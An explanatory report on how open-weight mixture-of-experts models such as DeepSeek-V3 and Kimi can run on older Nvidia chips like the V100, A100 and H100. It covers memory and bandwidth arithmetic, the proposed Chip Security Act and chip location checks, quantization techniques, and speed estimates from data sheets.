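# Running and Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Frontier Models on Older AI Chips

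## Open-weight models and the chips already sold

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download them and run or change the model. Some open-weight models now come close to the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026 and reported on its Kimi site that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot released the model's weights in November.

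Training a model of this class takes a large cluster of recent chips, but anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can copy the weights. The effect of export controls therefore depends partly on how much people who already have the weights still need new chips, because a government can restrict future chip shipments far more easily than it can recover chips shipped in 2021.

### Which chips count as old

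A legacy accelerator is an AI chip, whatever its speed, that was sold before a tracking requirement applied to it. The most important are three generations of Nvidia data-centre GPU, the V100, the A100 and the H100, together with the versions that Nvidia made for China. The H100 came out five years after the V100 and does 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast, and cloud companies still rent it out for serious work. It counts as legacy because no law has required its buyers to fit or accept any mechanism for checking where it is. Strictly speaking, the same is true of the newer B200s that customers have already received, but the B200 is included below for comparison, to show what a buyer of new hardware gets.

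The figures come from Nvidia's data sheets and refer to the fastest common version of each chip, which plugs into an eight-GPU server board. A TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. For the H100 and B200, Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Language models seldom meet that condition, so the table gives the lower speeds.

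| Chip | Year | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit speed | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 125 TFLOPS | no | no | no |
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 1.6 or 2.0 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | yes | no | no |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOPS | yes | yes | no |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,250 TFLOPS | yes | yes | yes |

BF16, FP8 and FP4 are 16-, 8- and 4-bit number formats. A "no" means that the chip has no circuits for computing in that format. It can still store numbers in the format and convert them before use, which takes extra computation. The V100 supports another 16-bit format, FP16, which covers a narrower range of values than BF16, the format most developers now use for training.

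From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold, memory bandwidth about fourfold and memory capacity a little more than twofold. An old chip has therefore fallen furthest behind in arithmetic speed and least behind in memory capacity. Which of these gaps matters depends on the job.

After the United States restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800. These had the same memory and arithmetic speed as the originals, but their links between chips ran at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100 and 900 GB/s for the H100. A tighter rule in October 2023 led to the H20, which has 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, both more than the H100, but only about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed. The H20 is poor for training but can be good for running a finished model.

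### What a model asks of a chip

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Nearly all large open models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, because the next token may use any sub-network. The number of active parameters, those used for one token, largely determines the computation per token.

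| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at 4 bits | 80 GB chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | December 2024, January 2025 | 671B | 37B | 336 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | 500 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284B | 13B | 142 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | 800 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | 744B | 40B in GLM-5, of the same size | 372 GB | 5 |
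| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The last two columns are calculated from each model's parameter count. A parameter stored in 4 bits takes half a byte, so DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes about 336 GB. Dividing that by the 80 GB of memory on an A100 or H100 and rounding up gives the number of chips needed to hold the model. This number is a minimum because it leaves no room for anything except the weights. At 8 bits the sizes double, so DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a server with eight of these chips.

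No model in the table fits in the memory of a single old GPU, but a group of them could have enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest, would fill 44 V100s with 32 GB each. Eight B200s would be a smaller and simpler setup, and their combined 1,440 GB would hold the weights with almost nothing to spare.

Running a model has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory again for each token.

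DeepSeek-V3 shows how far apart the arithmetic and bandwidth limits can be. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion. If a single H100 had enough memory to hold the model, its 989 TFLOPS would in theory suffice for about 13,000 tokens a second. But at 8 bits the chip would also have to read 37 GB for every new token, and at 3.35 TB/s it can do that only about 90 times a second. For a single user, the bandwidth limit is therefore nearly 150 times lower than the arithmetic limit. By the same calculation, an A100 would manage about 55 tokens a second, or about 60% of the H100's decode speed, with less than a third of its arithmetic speed. Real systems fall short of these ceilings. They also serve many users at once, so each read of the weights produces tokens for several users, and arithmetic speed matters more.

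Running a model also takes memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for all earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations in progress, so a machine with just enough memory for the weights may be limited to short texts and few conversations at once.

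In all the models above, the active parameters make up 3% to 6% of the total. This helps on old chips because each token takes little computation for a model of such ability, but the holder still needs a lot of memory, spread over many chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rule on a large scale. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to make this smuggling easier to detect. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill applied to chips in export-control classes 3A090 and 4A090, the second of which covers computers containing such chips.

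The A100 and H100 fall within 3A090, but the V100 does not. Under its October 2023 rule, the Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed in TFLOPS by the bit length of the number format. The A100 scores 4,992, just above the 4,800 at which 3A090 applies without further conditions. The V100 scores 2,000, and at that score 3A090 covers only chips with more performance per square millimetre than the V100. The Act's main duty would therefore not apply to a dealer who shipped V100s abroad after the Act took effect.

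The bill does not prescribe a single method for securing the chips it does cover. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the wording that a House committee passed in March, which requires a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. It may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits at predictable intervals give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The text that the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026 gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to impose the requirement.

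She also objects to the timetable. The original bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the law were signed in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

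The bill also doesn't require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund. A GPU found in the wrong country would trigger a report to Commerce but keep working.

As of early December 2026 the Act is not law, but its prospects are good. Its supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the July move to add three China-focused export measures to the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).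 Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators might release the defence package within days. The other two measures would bar sales to China of chips in the B200's class for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

### What it leaves out

The duty applies only when a chip is moved after the requirement takes effect. It does not cover an H100 that reached a data centre in Malaysia in 2023 and stays there, or one that has never left Ohio. In practice, it also does not reach chips already in China. Reselling them within the country would count as a transfer, but dealers in smuggled goods are unlikely to comply.

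Lawful resale abroad is the exception, because the words "reexported" and "in-country transferred" cover used chips as well as new ones. A Singaporean company that sold its old A100s to a foreign buyer in 2028 might well have to secure them first. Commerce has yet to write the rule, and it is unclear how it would treat hardware designed years before anyone thought of tracking it. Commerce could accept audits. It might also keep a register of exported chips and their users, which the bill makes optional and Rehman would make compulsory. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the bill to affect very few additional people and entities, since exporters of advanced chips generally need a licence already. The bill would newly apply to companies that make, sell or transfer such chips without needing a licence.

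Nvidia's own tracking software has a similar cut-off. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no start date and no list of covered chips. Nvidia lists the service as supporting the H100's generation and the two after it, but not the A100 or V100. Attestation, the signed proof that a GPU is genuine and nobody has tampered with it, works only on the two newest of the supported generations. The service also depends on a program that the owner installs on the server, so an owner can avoid monitoring by not installing it.

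Whether the industry could do more is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could of course do it. Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for new chips.

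### What location checks can do

The fullest assessment comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied how a regulator might verify a chip's location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results in October. The team judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods that failed on security were video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks around it. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification passed.

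A ping-based check times a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is within 100 km of the server. Delays along the route can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Using several servers narrows down the area.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods by cost and by the number of diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, chiefly to follow up on ping results. He wants the whole system only to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, and he thinks it is impossible to say how much smuggling the higher costs would deter. The bill, however, would let Commerce accept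 methods that CSET considers insecure. Newsroom America lists company attestations among the permitted options.

Pinging, the best method of checking a chip's location, is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported by Voltgrid News. That is too coarse to tell one data centre from its neighbour. A well-resourced adversary might also make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. Location checks don't show what a chip is running or who is using it, a serious gap when customers can rent chips from another continent. A server of H100s that passes every check in an approved data centre can run DeepSeek-V3, or a version with its safeguards removed, as well as a smuggled server can.

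## Storing a model in fewer bits on chips without FP8 or FP4

DeepSeek published V3 and R1 in FP8, a format in which the A100 cannot compute, and at 8 bits each model is slightly too large for a server with eight A100s. Quantization reduces the size of the weights by storing each number in fewer bits. Software can handle the unsupported format by converting the stored numbers to one the A100 supports just before the chip uses them.

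### Rounding a block of weights

Quantization software splits each table of weights into blocks, often of 128 neighbouring weights. For each block it chooses a scale, which is the distance between adjacent values the block can store. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number as a code. It stores the scale once per block. Multiplying a code by the scale gives back an approximate weight.

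An INT4 (4-bit integer) code can take 16 values, from −8 to 7. Suppose a block contains only the four weights below. The largest absolute value is 0.70, and dividing it by 7 gives a scale of 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
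| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0.00 |

With this method, no error can exceed half the scale, which is 0.05 here. The model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products, so some of the errors cancel. For inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 1, the original weights give a sum of −0.45 and the recovered weights give −0.50.

A single large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If the last weight were −2.10, the scale would rise to 0.30, the first weight would come back as 0.30 and the middle two as zero. Small blocks limit this error to a few weights. *MARLIN* (Frantar, Castro and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general formula that also helps when a block's range is not centred on zero. For b bits, the scale is s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1) and the code is (weight − min) / s, rounded. In the original example this gives a scale of about 0.075, but the minimum must be stored as well.

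Better methods choose codes that limit the effect of rounding error. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues adapt, rounds some weights and adjusts the others to compensate for the error. AWQ, another common method, reduces the rounding error in the weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs.

The scales take up memory too. One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. MXFP4, a 4-bit format that several developers now use, has an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits in total. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the scales increase the size of the weights from 1,400 GB to nearly 1,490 GB, which is more than the 1,440 GB of memory on eight B200s.

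Developers also keep some layers at higher precision. The Kimi K2 version used in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) stores only its routed experts, the sub-networks selected separately for each token, in INT4. Its attention layers, shared experts and output layer stay at 16 bits. The saving is still large because the routed experts hold nearly all the parameters. An INT4 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes about 159 GB, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-W4A8-FP8* by endnai, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It would take 142 GB if every weight took exactly 4 bits. Two 80 GB chips could hold the 159 GB version but would not have enough memory left to run it.

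### Compressing the weights alone, or the inputs as well

The methods described so far shrink only the weights. Engineers call this W4A16, for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes from its input. W4A16 saves memory on any chip and reduces the data the chip must read for each token. The chip still multiplies at 16 bits, so it does no less arithmetic.

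In W8A8, both weights and activations have 8 bits, and the chip can multiply them directly if it has circuits for the format. According to Chen's *低精度推理*, a Tsinghua University lecture on low-precision inference, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second in BF16, 624 trillion in INT8 and 1,248 trillion in INT4, but has no FP8 arithmetic. The H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 or INT8 as in BF16, but Nvidia dropped INT4 arithmetic from it. An A100 owner who wants faster arithmetic than BF16 therefore has to use integers, even when the developer released the model in FP8.

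Activations are harder to compress than weights because a few of them are far larger than the rest, and a single outlier widens the range that a shared scale must cover, which leaves less precision for the other values. Activations also change with every input, so the software has to quantize them as the model runs, whereas it can quantize the weights once, in advance, using slower methods. For these reasons, most systems that quantize activations stop at 8 bits.

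### How an A100 multiplies by 4-bit weights

A program can expand all the 4-bit weights to 16 bits and write them to the GPU's memory before running an ordinary multiplication, but this saves no bandwidth. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) explains that the multiplication then reads 16 bits per weight, while the user still loses accuracy to quantization.

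Frantar and colleagues wrote Marlin for A100-generation GPUs. It is a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU itself. The chip loads the 4-bit codes from main memory into a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits, and from there into registers, which hold the numbers each circuit is working on. Marlin expands the codes in the registers and passes the results straight to the multiplication circuits, without writing the expanded weights back to main memory. While the chip multiplies one batch of weights, it fetches the ones it will need a few steps later.

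The program can expand a 4-bit code q to FP16 quickly because neighbouring FP16 numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are exactly 1 apart. It takes the bit pattern for 1,024 and puts q in the lowest four bits, which gives the number 1,024 + q. It then subtracts 1,024 to get q, or 1,032 to get q − 8 if the codes represent values from −8 to 7. This is much faster than an ordinary conversion, and the chip can process two codes at once.

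Other versions of the kernel expand FP8 and FP4 weights in a similar way, so an A100 can run models stored in formats it cannot compute in. For AMD chips, SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, supports a kernel called Petit that runs models in Nvidia's FP4 format on the MI250 and MI300X. Training can also store data in a format the chip cannot compute in. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores and transmits activations in FP4 on H100-generation chips, which have no FP4 circuits, and does the main calculations in FP8.

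How well low-bit storage works depends on whether someone has tuned the kernel for the chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared 4-bit software on Nvidia's L4, a small GPU from the generation after the A100. A 7-billion-parameter model took 62 milliseconds per token in BF16. With weights stored at about 4 bits each, it took 45 milliseconds with Marlin and 17 with ExLlamaV2, whose 4-bit code suits the L4's generation.

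Chips with FP4 circuits have a speed advantage that no kernel can give to chips without them. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), each Blackwell GPU (the B200's generation) produced 9,087 tokens a second with FP8 multiplication and 16-bit attention. Switching to FP4 multiplication and FP8 attention raised that to 13,386, a 47% increase, and made input processing 42% faster.

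### Why the gain shrinks with many users

On an 80 GB A100, the speed advantage of 4-bit weights over 16-bit weights starts to shrink when the chip processes more than about 39 tokens at once, and it disappears at about 156. According to its data sheet, the chip can perform 312 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second, or about 156 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, so the chip has time for 78 operations while reading it. Each token needs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip can process about 39 tokens with each weight it reads before arithmetic limits its speed. A 16-bit weight takes four times as long to read, which raises that limit to about 156 tokens.

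Measurements by Frantar and colleagues follow this pattern. The table shows how many times faster three non-MoE models generated text on A100s with Marlin than with 16-bit weights. The batch size is the number of texts a model generates at once.

| Model and hardware | Batch of 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, one A100 | 2.90 | 2.69 | 1.71 | 1.18 |
| Llama-2-70B, two A100s | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.52 | 1.19 |
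| Llama-2-70B, eight A100s | 1.38 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Falcon-180B, eight A100s | 1.76 | 1.70 | 1.29 | 1.08 |

The gain is smaller on eight GPUs because each reads only a small share of the weights, and fixed delays and communication take up a larger share of the time. The largest open models always need many old GPUs, so their speedups should be closer to those in the lower rows.

At large batches, expanding the weights can even slow the model down. *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (2025) found Marlin up to 20% slower than 16-bit multiplication at a batch of 64, while the paper's own kernel matched the 16-bit speed. In tests in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), the advantage of compressed weights had disappeared by a batch of 256. Expanding the weights in a separate step may then be faster, since the work is spread over many tokens.

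Mixture-of-experts models keep the benefit at larger batch sizes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sends each token to 6 of its 256 routed experts in a layer, so a batch of 64 gives the average expert only one or two tokens. By the calculation above, an A100 would need a batch of almost 1,700 before the average expert received 39 tokens. The attention layers process every token, so they reach their limit at a much smaller batch size.

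8-bit activations should be most likely to help during prefill, which processes thousands of tokens at once. endnai tested this with the INT4 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory, expecting FP8 activations to make prefill 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A 24,000-token prompt took 1,658 milliseconds with 8-bit activations and 1,691 with 16-bit ones, but the difference was within the noise. endnai suggests that reading the experts' weights was still the bottleneck, and that attention, which is identical in both versions, takes much of the time. The second explanation seems more likely, because a prompt that long should give each expert enough tokens to pass the balance point.

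### Meituan's INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese delivery company Meituan wanted to run DeepSeek-R1 on A100s, which could not use the model's FP8 weights directly. Keeping the weights in BF16 would have doubled their size to 1,342 GB. According to Meituan's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model*, its search and recommendation team converted the weights to BF16 and then rounded them to INT8, so that the A100's integer circuits could do the multiplication.

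The team tried two ways of sharing scales: block-wise, with one scale for each 128-by-128 square of weights, and channel-wise, with one for each column. Each output of a layer is a sum along one column, so with channel-wise scaling the chip can add up all the integer products and apply the scale once at the end. With block-wise scaling, the scale changes every 128 weights, so the chip has to rescale 56 partial sums for each output in R1's main layers, which take 7,168 inputs. Channel-wise scaling takes less computation, but an outlier coarsens the grid for a full column of thousands of weights, rather than for a block that spans only 128 rows.

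Meituan compared BF16 with two INT8 versions on 32 A100s. One copy of the model needed all 32 GPUs in BF16 but only 16 in INT8, so the team ran two INT8 copies. The block-wise version produced 33% more text than BF16, and the channel-wise version up to 50% more. The theoretical gain is 100%, because INT8 halves the data and doubles the arithmetic speed. Communication between GPUs, attention and the rescaling probably account for much of the shortfall.

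Neither version lost measurable accuracy. The block-wise version scored 95.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, against 95.5% for BF16, and both scored 87.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These tests are easy for R1 and need only short answers, so they would not detect damage that appears in long reasoning.

Meituan released the weights, and SGLang lists options for running DeepSeek's models on 32 A100s at full precision, 16 with INT8, or 8 with 4-bit AWQ weights. With the 4-bit option, a model of this size fits in a single server that was on sale in 2020.

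### What each lost bit costs in quality

Large models lose little quality at 4 bits, even when the developer didn't design them for it. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* tested R1 and V3 at several bit widths and found little loss at 4 bits compared with FP8. It also introduced a 3-bit version that stores some parts of the model in more bits than others and performs nearly as well as the 4-bit version on most tasks.

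Storing a model in fewer bits lowers its reasoning scores more than its general-knowledge scores. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) measured Qwen3 and Phi-4 models at 4 and 3 bits. For Qwen3-30B, most reasoning scores fell by less than 4 points at 4 bits. The losses were greatest on hard problems with long solutions, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where a small error can affect many later steps. At 3 bits, the gap between the losses on reasoning and general tests widened. A seller's claim that a compressed model keeps its MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that it still reasons well.

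*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) covered 28 combinations of model and quantization method, and found that the versions that lost the most accuracy usually also produced the longest reasoning. With 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights alone, accuracy and length stayed close to the original. One 3-bit version still scored 71.6% on a reasoning test, but its reasoning was 32% longer than the BF16 model's. Going from 4 bits to 3 cuts the data read per token by a quarter, but with 32% more tokens the total is almost unchanged (0.75 × 1.32 = 0.99), so the user saves memory but almost no time.

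The choice of method matters a great deal below 3 bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives results for Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model. "Uniform" means all experts get the same number of bits, and "mixed" means the more sensitive experts get more.

| Bits per expert weight | Memory | MMLU | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
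| 16 | 96.8 GB | 67.9% | 72.7% |
| 3, uniform | 19.3 GB | 64.8% | 70.9% |
| 2.5, mixed | 16.1 GB | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| 2, mixed | 13.1 GB | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| 2, uniform | 13.1 GB | 42.8% | 58.7% |

*DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) applies the mixed approach to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose experts are already in FP4. Its software runs each layer with the original experts and with the compressed ones, then compares the results. The first few layers and others that proved sensitive to compression got 3 bits, the last got 4, and many of the rest got 2 for part of their weights.

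At 2 bits, reasoning models often fail to finish their answers. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit Qwen3 models repeated themselves and ran out of their token budgets, which could cancel the speed gained from smaller weights. It helped to give the 2-bit model a short plan written by the 16-bit model, or to add a monitor that detects loops and either accepts an earlier answer or passes the problem to the 16-bit model. Both fixes require the 16-bit model, and someone who chose 2 bits for lack of memory is unlikely to have room for it.

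Newer methods do better without that help. *RTAQ* (2026) compressed the routed experts of two Qwen models, with 35 and 80 billion parameters, to about 2 bits. The models kept 97.7% of their average score on mathematics, reasoning and coding tests, and their answers stayed close to the original length. Mixtral with mixed 2-bit experts kept 86% by the same measure. If RTAQ worked as well on DeepSeek-V3, the weights would take about 170 GB and fit on three A100s, but that is an extrapolation to a model more than eight times the size of the larger Qwen model.

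Labels for very low bit widths need checking because they can understate a model's size. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that a "2-bit" Qwen3-30B solved 50% of 40 hard mathematics problems and hit its length limit on 40%, while the 4-bit version solved 65% and hit the limit on 25%. But the "2-bit" version also stores a separate table of values for every expert, which brings it to 7.23 bits per weight, more than the 4-bit version uses.

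None of these tests measures agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and could be affected more by small losses in accuracy. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and steps are independent and mistakes final, it completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. At 99.0% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so this is close to a worst case, but it is a reason not to infer an agent's reliability from scores on short questions.

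### Models trained to run at 4 bits

Since late 2025, some developers have done the rounding themselves, using quantization-aware training. The model trains with rounded weights and adjusts to the errors they introduce. Moonshot used this method to prepare the INT4 expert weights in Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes the procedure. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of each expert weight. At every step it rounds the copy to FP4, converts the result to FP8 and runs the model with these rounded weights, so that the measured error includes the effect of rounding. It then updates the 32-bit copy as if no rounding had happened, because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere and its slope can't show whether to raise or lower a weight. Over many steps the weights move towards values that still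 work well once rounded. When the model generated answers for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek ran it with the actual FP4 weights, so that training rewarded the same behaviour users would later see.

DeepSeek introduced this after the main training run, for the expert weights and one part of the attention mechanism. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* describes a similar approach that starts with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after the main run. K3 uses MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, which Moonshot says it chose for broad hardware compatibility. With these 4-bit weights, K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier edition of the command-line agent test, compared with 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can evidently be a strong agent with 4-bit weights if its developer trains it that way.

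This removes most of the quality penalty for older chips. A100 owners used to run a rough 4-bit copy of a model that others ran at 8 or 16 bits. Now the 4-bit weights are the original, and an A100 can expand them to BF16 without error because BF16 can represent every FP4 value multiplied by its scale. The A100 then multiplies by the same weights as a B200, so any quality the developer gave up by choosing FP4 is lost on both chips. The A100 can also keep the activations at 16 bits, which is more precise than the 8 bits K3 is designed for.

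Converting such a model to INT4 brings some of the loss back. FP4 values are unevenly spaced (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives), and an even grid would need 25 levels to include them all. INT4 has 16, so some weights are rounded again. In endnai's tests, though, INT4 weights ran 9 to 13% faster than FP4 weights through Marlin. endnai checked quality only on three GSM8K problems, and compared two INT4 versions with each other, not with DeepSeek's original.

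### Why V100s are harder

In theory, the V100 should benefit from 4-bit weights about as much as the A100, but the activations pose a difficulty. The V100 performs about 139 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its balance point is about 35 tokens, compared with about 39 for the A100.

The V100's matrix circuits accept only FP16, whose largest number is 65,504, compared with about 3.4 × 10^38 for BF16. A model trained in BF16 may produce an occasional activation of 100,000, which does no harm on an A100. On a V100 it becomes infinity, and later calculations can turn that into meaningless values that spread through the rest of the text. Compressing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the overflow occurs in the activations.

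An engineer can run the affected layers in 32-bit arithmetic, at about an eighth of the V100's FP16 speed, or scale the values down before they overflow and scale them back up afterwards. Both methods require finding where each new model overflows, and a short test may miss overflows that occur only with long or unusual inputs.

V100 owners also can't reuse the A100's software unchanged. Marlin copies weights directly into the fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits while other work continues, using an instruction that Nvidia introduced with the A100. A V100 has to pass the data through its registers first, so it needs its own kernel. Meituan's approach wouldn't speed up the arithmetic either, because the V100's matrix circuits cannot multiply 8-bit integers.

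## Speed on one node and across many

With 4-bit weights, a server with eight A100s can hold a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. How fast the model runs depends on the chips' arithmetic speed, their memory bandwidth, the links between them and the software. The first two are on data sheets, so anyone can roughly estimate the model's speed before renting or buying hardware.

### Estimating speed from a data sheet

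Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out a simple model of inference (running a trained model). In each stage, the chips do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory at the same time, so the stage takes about as long as the slower of the two.

For prefill:

arithmetic time = B × L × (2N + A) / F

data time = (W + B × L × K) / M

For each decode step, which produces one token per user:

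arithmetic time = B × (2N + A) / F

data time = (W + B × C × K) / M

The last column below gives the values for DeepSeek-V3 stored at 4 bits on eight A100s, with one user who enters 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Users at once | 1 |
| L | Input length | 8,000 tokens |
| C | Average number of earlier tokens | 4,000 in prefill, 8,500 in decode |
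| N | Active parameters | 37 billion |
| A | Attention operations per token | 16 billion in prefill, 136 billion in decode |
| W | Weights the chips must read | 336 GB in prefill, 18.5 GB in decode |
| K | KV cache per token | 62 KB |
| F | Combined 16-bit speed | 2,496 TFLOPS |
| M | Combined memory bandwidth | 16 TB/s |

W differs between the stages because a long prompt uses nearly all the experts, while a single new token uses only a few. W rises back towards the full 336 GB when the model decodes for many users at once.

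Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so A grows with the length of the text:

A = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × C × heads × layers

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and its keys and values (d_k and d_v) are 128 numbers long. To save memory, it caches one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token in each layer, which all the heads share. During decode it computes attention directly on these vectors. Because they are four times as long as the keys and values, this quadruples the attention arithmetic for a given length of text, but it greatly reduces the data the chips must read.

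In the example, arithmetic limits prefill speed, taking 0.29 seconds compared with 0.02 seconds for data movement. Bandwidth limits decode speed, because each step takes 1.2 milliseconds of data movement and only 0.08 milliseconds of arithmetic.

At 1.2 milliseconds per token, the server would produce more than 800 tokens a second, which is far too optimistic. Epoch AI found that its uncorrected model overestimated real speeds fivefold on average. In its corrected model, fitted to fix this, chips reach 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, and each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also covers the time GPUs spend sending data to one another. With these corrections, prefill in the example takes 0.45 seconds and each new token takes 9 milliseconds, or about 110 tokens a second.

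Epoch AI fitted the corrections to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 on newer Nvidia chips, so they may not hold for A100s. A test by the IT company CROZ suggests that they hold for prefill but not for decode. In CROZ's *DeepSeek V3 0324* (2025), eight A100s ran a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3. With a 9,685-token prompt, the first output token arrived after 0.73 seconds, compared with an estimate of 0.56 seconds. Each later token took 44 milliseconds, almost five times the estimate, so the user got about 22 tokens a second.

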